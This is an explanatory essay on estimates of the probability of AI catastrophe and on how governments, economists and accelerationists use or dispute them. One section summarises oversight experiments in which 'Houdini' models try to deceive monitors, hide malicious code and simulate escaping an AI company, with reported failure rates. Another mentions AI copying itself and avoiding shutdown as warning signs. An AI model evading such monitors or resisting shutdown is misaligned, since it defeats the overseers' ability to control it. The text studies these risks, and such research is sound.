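Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. This advice doesn't depend on the arithmetic. The two added questions are good, and an expert could answer them in words.

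### Ranges, distributions and sets

A range is the simplest way to show uncertainty, but its meaning can be unclear. "Between 5% and 30%" might mean that the speaker expects their estimate to fall in that range after more research, or that the estimates of people they respect span that range.

A full probability distribution can show how much someone expects research to change their estimate. Suppose Ana thinks a year of research would leave her estimate at either 1% or 19%, with equal probability, while Ben expects to stay at 10% whatever he reads. Both now say 10%, but only Ana has a reason to pay for the research. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates used a distribution to stress that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. Lohn objects that people have to choose a shape for the distribution, such as a bell curve, and can rarely justify their choice.

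Other people use a set of probabilities instead of a single one, an approach known as imprecise probability. If a ticket pays $100 after a catastrophe, someone whose set runs from 2% to 20% would buy it for less than $2 and sell it for more than $20, but would do neither at prices in between. This again assumes that someone survives to pay. Evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not would move this person's range to between 17% and 71%.

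Claiming total ignorance doesn't work as well. Someone whose set contains every probability between 0 and 100% will still have all of them after the same evidence, so they can never learn anything. A six-sided die with stars on one to four faces is an easier case, because the probability of rolling a star must lie between 1/6 and 4/6. Belief and plausibility are the lower and upper ends of that range, although Lohn warns that they don't always work as limits on a probability, especially after someone combines conflicting expert opinions.

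### Forecasts that depend on a policy

A government that wants to know how its decision would affect the risk can ask for two probabilities, like the diplomat's estimates with and without a treaty, but it needs to word the questions carefully.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, governments have an 80% chance of being frightened into signing a treaty, which cuts the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 20%. If AI is easy to control, they have only a 10% chance of signing, and the treaty cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. The treaty halves the risk either way. Yet the probability of catastrophe is about 16% if governments sign and 5% if they don't, because they are more likely to sign if AI is hard to control.

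A minister who read those two figures might conclude that treaties are dangerous. The forecaster should instead compare the same world with and without the treaty. If governments signed today, whatever their reasons, the risk would be 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%, compared with 13.4% if they didn't. Yudkowsky also starts from a policy when he asks what minimum policy would prevent extinction, but he doesn't ask for these probabilities.

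### Warning signs that would change people's minds

Forecasters can also say which near-term events would change their estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptical and concerned forecasters, who looked for such events that could happen by 2030. One of the best was a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics who were unmoved by theoretical arguments said that a real demonstration would worry them more. The concerned group would be reassured if several more years passed without one.

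The estimates have to be consistent, as in the power grid cyberattack example. A forecaster who now says 20%, and would say 26% after such a finding and 14% without one, must give the finding a 50% chance. A listener can check the arithmetic today and, in 2030, check whether the forecaster changed their estimate as they said they would.

The two groups mostly needed different questions. The concerned group's most useful ones were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power. Many popular measures of AI progress, along with its near-term economic effects, would have been little help to either group in judging the risk. For at least half of each group, the institute found a question at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether AI would cause a catastrophe. That is modest, but a forecaster who has only p(doom) has nothing to check before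 2100.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate, before they build superintelligence, the probability that it will escape human control. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls this probability the "Compton constant". PC Gamer quotes him as saying that it's "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", and reports that he hopes a shared method would create political pressure for safety measures.

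The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton and the fear that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a copy of a Guardian article, Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds. In Buck's account, the highest risk he would accept was about three in a million. Engels and colleagues give three in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal. The physicists had a theory of how a hot atmosphere would gain and lose energy. Scientists who study asteroids also have a theory to work from, but no one estimating the risk from superintelligence does.

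Engels and colleagues made AI models play four games against each other. In each game, a "Houdini" tried to defeat oversight and a "Guard" tried to stop it. The games were the party game Mafia, a debate before a judge, a contest to hide malicious code in a program, and a simulated escape from an AI company. The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%.

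They then modelled a chain of oversight, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. When the first Guard and the final Houdini were 400 points apart in general ability, the best chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in the debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the simulated escape. Even the debate result is poor, because a judge tossing a coin would be right half the time.

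The Guardian article reports that Tegmark estimates the Compton constant at 90%. The simulated escape also had a failure rate of about 90%, but that result can't confirm his estimate. Engels and colleagues point out that role-playing an escape differs from escaping, and that their games are much simpler than real oversight. They suggest repeating the work in more realistic settings to estimate the constant.

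A single probability of failure isn't enough if people have to pass the same test repeatedly and any failure is permanent. If the risk of failing each test is *p*, the chance of still being in control after *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one test a year and a 10% risk each time, that chance falls to 50% in 6.6 years. With a 1% risk, it takes 69 years.

### Assessing AI like a reactor

Nuclear engineers usually estimate the chance of a meltdown by combining the probabilities of smaller failures, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Carlsmith combined his six steps in much the same way, but the engineers often have known failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves. The American government's Reactor Safety Study used this method on a large scale in 1975.

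Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turned probabilistic risk assessment into a workbook for AI developers and regulators. Assessors trace paths from an AI system's abilities to harm, then place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, such as one spanning a factor of ten. They write down their assumptions and combine the results in a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands to exact probabilities because a language model has no separate parts like a reactor's and may also fail in new ways, as if a reactor's control system could rewrite its own logic.

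The most detailed numerical work covers cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models that combine the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage done. If AI raised all four by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴). AI available at the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine models. But nine human experts supplied estimates for only one of the risk models, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

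Loss of control is much harder to model. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) conclude that this kind of calculation fails at every stage. There is no agreed list of steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of whether an AI is inclined to misbehave are too immature. They instead looked for weaknesses in how a typical AI company oversees its own coding agents. In published safety rules, they found that someone had the authority to expand the use of an AI system before an audit but nobody had matching authority to restrict it, a gap that a company could fix without knowing its Compton constant.

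By September 2026 even the models of misuse lacked basic data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which Lohn co-wrote, reports on a workshop of 22 experts. Tests show what AI models can do, but not how often people would use those abilities to cause harm. Records of cyberattacks often don't show whether AI helped. As more attackers use AI, it also becomes harder to tell how successful they would be without it. Most risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that writes better malware is probably better at avoiding detection too.

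Jackson and colleagues add that many models cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so their totals may be lower bounds. Such models are poorly suited to certifying a system as safe. They may still help to compare precautions, since two models can give different estimates of the total damage but identify the same precaution as preventing the most. Researchers can't yet test the models against real AI catastrophes, but they can test parts of them, for instance by measuring in an experiment how much an AI helps novice hackers.

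The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it. Anthropic publishes risk reports, but summarises its conclusions in words. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that one section of the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion of "very low" risk. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Without numbers for the two grades, readers can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

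## What can a government do with an uncertain estimate?

A minister who hears that the risk is "low", or between 1% and 20%, still has to decide what to do. The minister can start by working out the probability at which the best decision would change. If every estimate the minister takes seriously is on the same side of that threshold, the minister can act without knowing which one is right.

### Finding the threshold

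American government agencies value a life saved by a safety rule at about $10 million. They work this out mainly from the extra pay people want for slightly more dangerous jobs. At that rate, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion.

Suppose a programme of safety research and testing costs $10 billion and would cut the risk of AI killing everyone by a hundredth, from 20% to 19.8% for example. If the risk is *p*, the benefit to Americans is *p* × 1% × $3,300 trillion, or *p* × $33 trillion. The programme breaks even when *p* is about 0.03% ($10 billion divided by $33 trillion).

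Suppose that a long halt to the development of more capable models would cost $33 trillion, a little more than a year of American output, and would cut the risk, *p*, by a fifth. The halt's benefit is *p* × $660 trillion, so it breaks even when *p* is 5%.

| Estimate of the risk | Benefit of the $10 billion programme | Benefit of the $33 trillion halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $0.33 billion | $6.6 billion |
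| 0.38% (XPT superforecasters) | $125 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| 1% | $330 billion | $6.6 trillion |
| 20% | $6.6 trillion | $132 trillion |

People who put the risk at 0.38%, 1% or 20% should all support the research programme, and only someone near 0.001% should oppose it. Those supporters should still disagree about the halt, which is worth four times its cost if the risk is 20% but a fifth of its cost if the risk is 1%.

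A government that mostly believes the 0.001% estimate might still pay for the research. If it sees even a 3% chance that the 1% estimate is right, its overall probability is about 0.03%, which is enough for the research to break even.

These sums are rough, because the $10 million figure comes from small risks and hardly anyone could pay $2 million to escape a 20% chance of death. The result depends as much on the assumed effect of the policy as on the risk. If the research cut the risk by only a thousandth, the threshold would rise to 0.3%. If a halt made catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, no estimate of *p* could justify the halt on these grounds.

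### A package that might pay for itself

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this kind of analysis to a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, and assume the package would lower the chance of one by at least 0.1 percentage points.

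Each American's chance of dying would then fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7% a year, as if the whole benefit arrived after ten years, which leaves $646 billion. With assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

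The figure of 0.1 percentage points is itself a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to picture a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They claim only that the risks exceed some low value, not that published risk estimates are accurate.

AI safety and governance would take up to $10 billion of the money. On the same cautious assumptions, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about one in 65,000, or 0.0015 percentage points. To support the spending, someone who puts the decade's risk from AI at 1% would have to believe that it could remove about a six-hundredth of that risk. Anyone whose estimate is 0.001% should oppose the spending, because even removing the risk entirely would not be worth $10 billion.

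### Charles Jones's spending model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of people. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

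Jones's model has a single moment of danger, ten years away. In the baseline case the risk is 1%, and no amount of spending can lower it below 0.5%. Spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. The model gives no weight to future generations. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Jones also ran ten million simulations, with risks spread evenly between zero and 2% and a range of values for the other assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of the simulations it was nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the model for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

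The baseline answer is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. It would reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at that value of life is worth about $33,000 per person. Even removing the whole 1% risk would be worth only $100,000.

The model appears to charge for the spending once, as if it lasted a single year, while counting ten years of its effect on the risk. Charging for all ten years has the same effect as dividing the value of life by ten, so the risk has to be ten times as high to justify the same budget. The table shows what the model gives in each case, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged. (Jones reports the first column's results for risks up to 2%. The rest follow from his formula.)

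| Risk over ten years | Best spending, as Jones calculates it | Best spending, charging for all ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP a year | Nothing |
| 1% | 15.8% | Nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% | Nothing |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 46% | 23.2% |

In both columns, the probability matters most near the threshold, which is about 0.24% in the first and 2.4% in the second. Well above the threshold, the budget grows much more slowly than the risk. In the first column, raising the risk from 1% to 20% only triples the budget.

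Jones may still be right that we spend too little. In his baseline, $10 billion would remove about 0.01% of the risk, roughly 90 times less than the research programme in the earlier example would remove. If the first few billion dollars would fund unusually useful work, a 1% risk would easily justify spending them. The decision depends as much on how much risk a dollar of safety research removes, which nobody has measured, as on p(doom).

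### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what chance of extinction a government acting for all of humanity should accept in return for much faster growth. In their model, the economy grows by 1.75% a year as long as people make the important decisions. If AI takes over those decisions, growth might rise to 30% a year, but the AI might also kill everyone immediately. The government should accept the gamble only if the probability of extinction is below

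*p* = 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁,

where *W*₀ is the total well-being people can expect without the takeover, and *W*₁ is what they can expect if it goes well. With future well-being discounted at 3% a year, the answer depends enormously on θ, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Growiec and Prettner find that the highest acceptable risk is about 45% when θ is 1, 0.28% when it is 1.5 and 0.001% when it is 2. They consider 1.5 realistic and conclude that nobody should build such an AI unless it is almost completely safe.

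The acceptable risk falls so steeply because, when θ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. People already close to that ceiling would gain little from an economic boom compared with what they would lose in extinction. How close they are depends on how far they live above bare subsistence, the point at which the model sets well-being to zero.

A back-calculation from their published results suggests that Growiec and Prettner assume people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, subsistence would then be $1 a year. The second column of results below uses $1,000 a year instead.

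| θ | Highest acceptable risk, as published | With subsistence at $1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

In the published model, a government should make the same decision whether the existential risk is 1% or 20%. It should go ahead if θ is 1 and refuse if θ is 1.5 or 2. The probability does affect the decision with the higher subsistence level and θ at 1.5, where the government should go ahead at 1% and refuse at 20%.

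Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people should pay to remove the risk if AI is coming anyway. With θ at 1, they should permanently give up 87.5% of their consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The same formula gives 98% for a 20% risk, 19% for a 1% risk and 0.02% for a 0.001% risk. For small risks, the payment is roughly proportional to the probability.

They write that even LeCun's low estimate would justify paying at least 10% a year. But that calculation uses a 1% chance that AI kills everyone when it takes over and a further 1% chance that it does so 50 years later. LeCun's estimate is below 0.01%, mostly because he doesn't expect a takeover. A 0.01% risk of immediate extinction would justify paying about 0.2%.

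### Does a government owe people a better reason?

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the evidence for the numbers, and they also argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on AI models that anyone can download. The restriction would hurt researchers and companies who benefit from these models, so the government would have to justify it. Citing a forecast of 10% wouldn't be enough if the forecasters couldn't explain that number. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to a company using such forecasts in its own decisions.

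But a government that lets companies build superintelligence also exposes people to a risk they haven't agreed to. It must believe the risk is small enough to allow, and reasonable people reject that belief too. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction. That is a good rule for books and religions, which mostly affect people who choose them, but it is less convincing for a project that might kill bystanders.

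A threshold makes the government's task easier. To defend the $10 billion research programme, it only has to argue that the risk is above 0.03%, and an objector has to explain why the risk is lower. To defend the $33 trillion halt, the government has to argue that the risk is above 5%, and the complaint about unexplained numbers is much stronger against that claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that tiny probabilities can dominate decisions when the stakes are enormous. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a very small chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they might give up on earth. Some people make a similar argument about extinction by counting everyone who might ever live among its victims. If that is a quadrillion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to a million expected deaths, and preventing extinction could take priority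 over almost anything else.

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to concern for the far future, but they agree that a democratic government can't base its policy on it. Such a policy could require high taxes and cuts to medical care, parks and pensions in return for minute reductions in risk, and voters would reject that. Their own calculation therefore counts only deaths from catastrophes in the next decade. On that basis, small probabilities justify only small budgets. For example, removing a one-in-a-billion risk to 330 million Americans would be worth about $3.3 million.

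A 1% risk is also far too large to compare to Pascal's wager, which relies on a vanishingly small chance. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster within a decade. They put this at around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, and people already wear seat belts to reduce that smaller risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic action, so their objection is that nobody has produced evidence showing the risk to be 1%.

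### Limits for aircraft and reactors

Governments already set limits on the probability of some disasters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's annual risk of killing a given member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

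If the same limits applied to AI, most published estimates would exceed them. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is roughly 1% a year, a hundred times the British limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the limit but about 50 times the broadly acceptable level.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test a new aircraft for long enough to observe a failure rate of one per billion hours. Regulators rely on calculations and engineering judgement instead, which shows that a state can legitimately base regulation on a probability nobody has observed. But engineers can test the parts that go into those calculations, and nobody can yet do the same for superintelligence.

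The aviation standard also requires the manufacturer to show that the aircraft is safe. If regulators applied the same rule to AI companies, with a limit of one in a million, each company would have to show that its risk was below that limit. Ignorance about the risk would count against approval, and the government wouldn't have to defend its own p(doom).

AI companies mostly use a different kind of limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that they set capability thresholds, levels of performance at which they promise to add particular safeguards. Many also judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with some baseline, but they don't agree on the baseline. If each company compares its new model with the riskiest one already on sale, ten releases that each add half a percentage point of risk could all look acceptable, even though together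 they raise the total by five points.

### Rules that avoid a single number

Under a precautionary rule, a government would forbid the development of superintelligence until someone showed that it was safe. Such a rule suits a disaster that nobody could reverse. But a government can't demand proof of safety against every imaginable disaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments don't spend much time worrying about alien invasion. To decide which dangers are plausible enough to take seriously, a government needs at least a rough probability. Precaution can also be a reason not to delay AI, because people might die whom AI would have saved.

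Under a worst-case rule, which is stricter still, the government chooses the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If building superintelligence could end in extinction and a ban could at worst leave people poorer, the government would choose a ban, whether the chance of extinction was 20% or one in a trillion. This makes the rule even less sensitive to probability than Pascal's wager. The rule can't settle the choice if humanity could also die out under a ban, for example in a pandemic that AI would have stopped.

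A gentler version works out each policy's regret, which is how much worse it would be than the best policy available, under each estimate of the risk. The government then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose it can choose either the research programme or the halt from the earlier example, but not both. If the risk is 0.1%, choosing the halt wastes about $32 trillion. If the risk is 20%, choosing the research programme costs about $92 trillion more than the halt would have. The halt's largest regret is smaller, so under this rule the government should choose it.

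The government can make this decision without assigning a probability to each estimate, but the result depends heavily on which estimates it includes. If the highest were 8%, the largest regret from choosing the research would be $17 trillion, and the government should choose the research instead. The choice changes when the highest estimate is about 10%. A single forecaster with an extreme view could therefore decide the policy, unless somebody first ruled that view out.

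Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. Pandemic defences are an example. Shulman and Thornley note that a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century and that Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A programme that lowered the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year. The programme would also help protect people if someone used AI to design a pathogen, however likely that is.

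The weakness of this approach is that it rules out expensive measures that would be worthwhile only if the risk were high. The $10 billion research programme fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test because it would be a waste if the risk were really 0.001%. A reader of their essay asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful on balance if the risk *is* high. A government that adopts only measures it would want anyway acts as if it had settled on a low estimate.

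Governments can partly get around the uncertainty by preparing now to act later. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes an AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require companies to maintain ways of shutting down their advanced systems. Preparing to shut systems down costs much less than shutting them down, so a lower estimate of the risk can justify it. But the preparation is useful only if a clear warning comes while the systems can still be shut down.

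### What lawmakers have written down

Alarm about AI in September 2026 pushed the issue up Congress's agenda. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new regulator similar to those for nuclear energy and aircraft. But the best-known bills, as reported, set no probability of catastrophe that would trigger government action.

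The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would set companies' duties according to what their systems can do (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's account of the bill gives no figure for how likely the catastrophe would have to be.

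An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, came closer to asking for an official estimate. Proposed by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, it would have the Department of Energy run tests to investigate the likelihood of loss of control and other serious incidents. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would apply to any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, but describes no threshold for risk.

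In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill with a numerical threshold for harm. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* compares the clause to one in California's SB 53. At the time, Congress had not passed an AI law.

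Under Anthropic's draft, a federal judge would have to decide what "foreseeable" and "imminent" mean. A 50% chance that a model will help kill 60 people next month, which amounts to 30 expected deaths, would probably qualify. A 0.1% chance that it will lead to everyone on Earth dying within ten years amounts to about eight million expected deaths, but a judge could reasonably find that it is not imminent.

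## What do accelerationists say about the estimates?

Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, and think that slowing it down does more harm than good. They either dismiss estimates of AI catastrophe or say that the estimates leave out the harm that delay would cause.

### From a joke on Twitter to a manifesto

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of an online conversation, he recalls that the name began as a way to troll effective altruists. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding text from July 2022, presents a physics-based theory that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy. It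 gives life, intelligence and capitalism as examples, and says people should help the process along.

The investor Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). In it, he professed a belief in accelerationism and listed "existential risk" among the names of what he called a sixty-year campaign against technology. His venture capital firm reposted a podcast episode about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, in January 2026. Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument at a summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that the future of AI would be won by building, not by hand-wringing about safety.

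Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered the manifesto in November 2023 with a defensive version of accelerationism that he called d/acc. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, more than those that help attackers. Buterin has put his p(doom) at about 10%. In 2025 he described an emergency measure that would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

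Some people who build AI also think the risk is high. Häggström (2026) complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI early that year but still insisted on pushing forward. Amodei later called for a slowdown, in September. People in this position usually accept that the estimates mean something, but argue that if they stopped, someone worse would build AI first.

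### "What is the testable hypothesis?"

Andreessen argued against the estimates in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He called the fear of extinction unscientific, and asked what would falsify it and how anyone would know that we were entering a danger zone. He also thinks the fear is a category error, because AI is not alive and won't develop a wish to kill people any more than a toaster will.

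He opens the essay by forecasting that AI will not destroy the world. That forecast fails the same test, because no observation available in 2023 could have falsified it. His comparison of AI to a toaster implies a p(doom) of about zero, since a toaster has practically no chance of wiping out humanity.

The fear also doesn't depend on AI being alive. A chess program has no feelings about its opponent, but it will still take the opponent's queen if that helps it win. People who worry about superintelligence expect it to choose actions well enough to reach some goal its makers did not intend, whether or not it is alive or has feelings. Andreessen's question about the danger zone is fair, and the sceptical and concerned forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together did name some events that would change their minds.

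The *Notes* also tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would be clever but not conscious, confidently predicting that conscious ones will outcompete them. They add that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. Someone who agrees might put the chance of machines replacing humanity at 90% and feel no alarm, because they wouldn't count it as a catastrophe. Evidence about probabilities wouldn't settle whether it is one.

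### What would a year's delay cost?

Andreessen says that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". A milder claim, that "doomerism" has an unpriced opportunity cost, appears in the notes to a debate with the founders of e/acc on the podcast Moment of Zen. This is the accelerationists' best point, because a p(doom) covers the deaths that AI might cause but leaves out those it might prevent.

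About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, out of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. If a superintelligence that turned out well would immediately end all these deaths, launching it a year later would mean 62 million more deaths, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. If only people alive today count, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points (62 million divided by 8.2 billion).

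If the risk is high, a smaller reduction is enough to justify a delay, because many of the people who die while waiting would have died in the launch anyway. If the risk today is *p*, the delay has to lower it by about (1 − *p*) × 0.75 percentage points.

| Risk of extinction if AI launches today | Reduction needed to justify a year's delay | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.75 points | More than all of it |
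| 1% | 0.74 points | 74% |
| 10% | 0.68 points | 7% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should not wait a year even if waiting would make AI perfectly safe, but at 20% they should wait if a year of safety research would remove a thirtieth of the risk.

The delay argument therefore depends on a probability of catastrophe, so nobody can consistently make it while claiming that such probabilities mean nothing. An accelerationist who counts the 62 million deaths and ignores the risk assumes that a delay would prevent almost no deaths from extinction, which is itself an estimate. Cowen's case for going ahead with AI had the same problem. The 62 million figure is also a forecast, because it depends on AI curing everything, and forecasters have no better record on that than on extinction.

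The result changes a great deal with other assumptions. The table below gives the reduction needed when the risk is small.

| Assumption | Reduction needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths, and only people alive today count | 0.75 points |
| AI prevents a third of deaths | 0.25 points |
| AI adds ten years to each life | 0.15 points |
| AI ends all deaths, and 100 billion future people count at 1% of a living person each | 0.67 points |
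| The same 100 billion people count fully | 0.06 points |
| A quadrillion future people count fully | 0.000006 points |

(The third row assumes that people have 40 years left on average, so extinction would cost each of them 50 years and a year's delay would cost each person who died 10.)

How quickly the cures arrive matters less. If AI took twenty years to end death, a year's delay would add the deaths from the twenty-first year instead of the first. But people could still use existing AI to develop drugs during a pause in building superintelligence, and any deaths prevented that way don't count against the pause.

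For a purely selfish person, whether a delay is worthwhile would depend on their age. A 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, so they should accept a year's delay that cut the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points. Someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year should accept the same delay only if it cut the risk by almost ten points.

Counting future people doesn't justify waiting forever, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept more. For example, suppose other dangers have a 0.3% chance of destroying humanity each year, and safety research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year. Humanity then has the best chance of surviving if people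 wait until the risk from AI has fallen to about 3%, which takes about 19 years if it starts at 20%.

### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who did much to make existential risk a subject of study, gives the most careful version of the delay argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he rejects the comparison of AI to Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and will die without it.

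He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *p* is the probability that AI kills everyone. This holds for any *p* below 97%. If AI would add only 20 years, *p* would have to be below 33%.

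The 97% has an obvious shock value, but hardly anyone proposes never building superintelligence. Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. In the simplest version of his model, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which research shrinks it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The second and third columns below give his results when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The third column gives less weight to life in the distant future, by 3% a year.

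| Risk today | Best delay, as published | With 3% discounting | Without discounting, using the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 25 years |

The last column corrects for an assumption that makes waiting look too costly. To give people an average of 40 years to live, Bostrom has one person in 40 die every year, starting now. That would mean about 205 million deaths next year, more than three times the number implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. In reality most people alive today will die decades from now, so a short delay costs far fewer lives than his model implies. Using 0.75% for *m*₀ increases the best delay at a 20% risk from eight months to about eleven years, by which time the risk would have fallen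 to 6%. (The corrected delays are somewhat too long, especially the longest ones, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.)

Bostrom's more elaborate models favour moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing, often for a few months or years, before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers could study the actual system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

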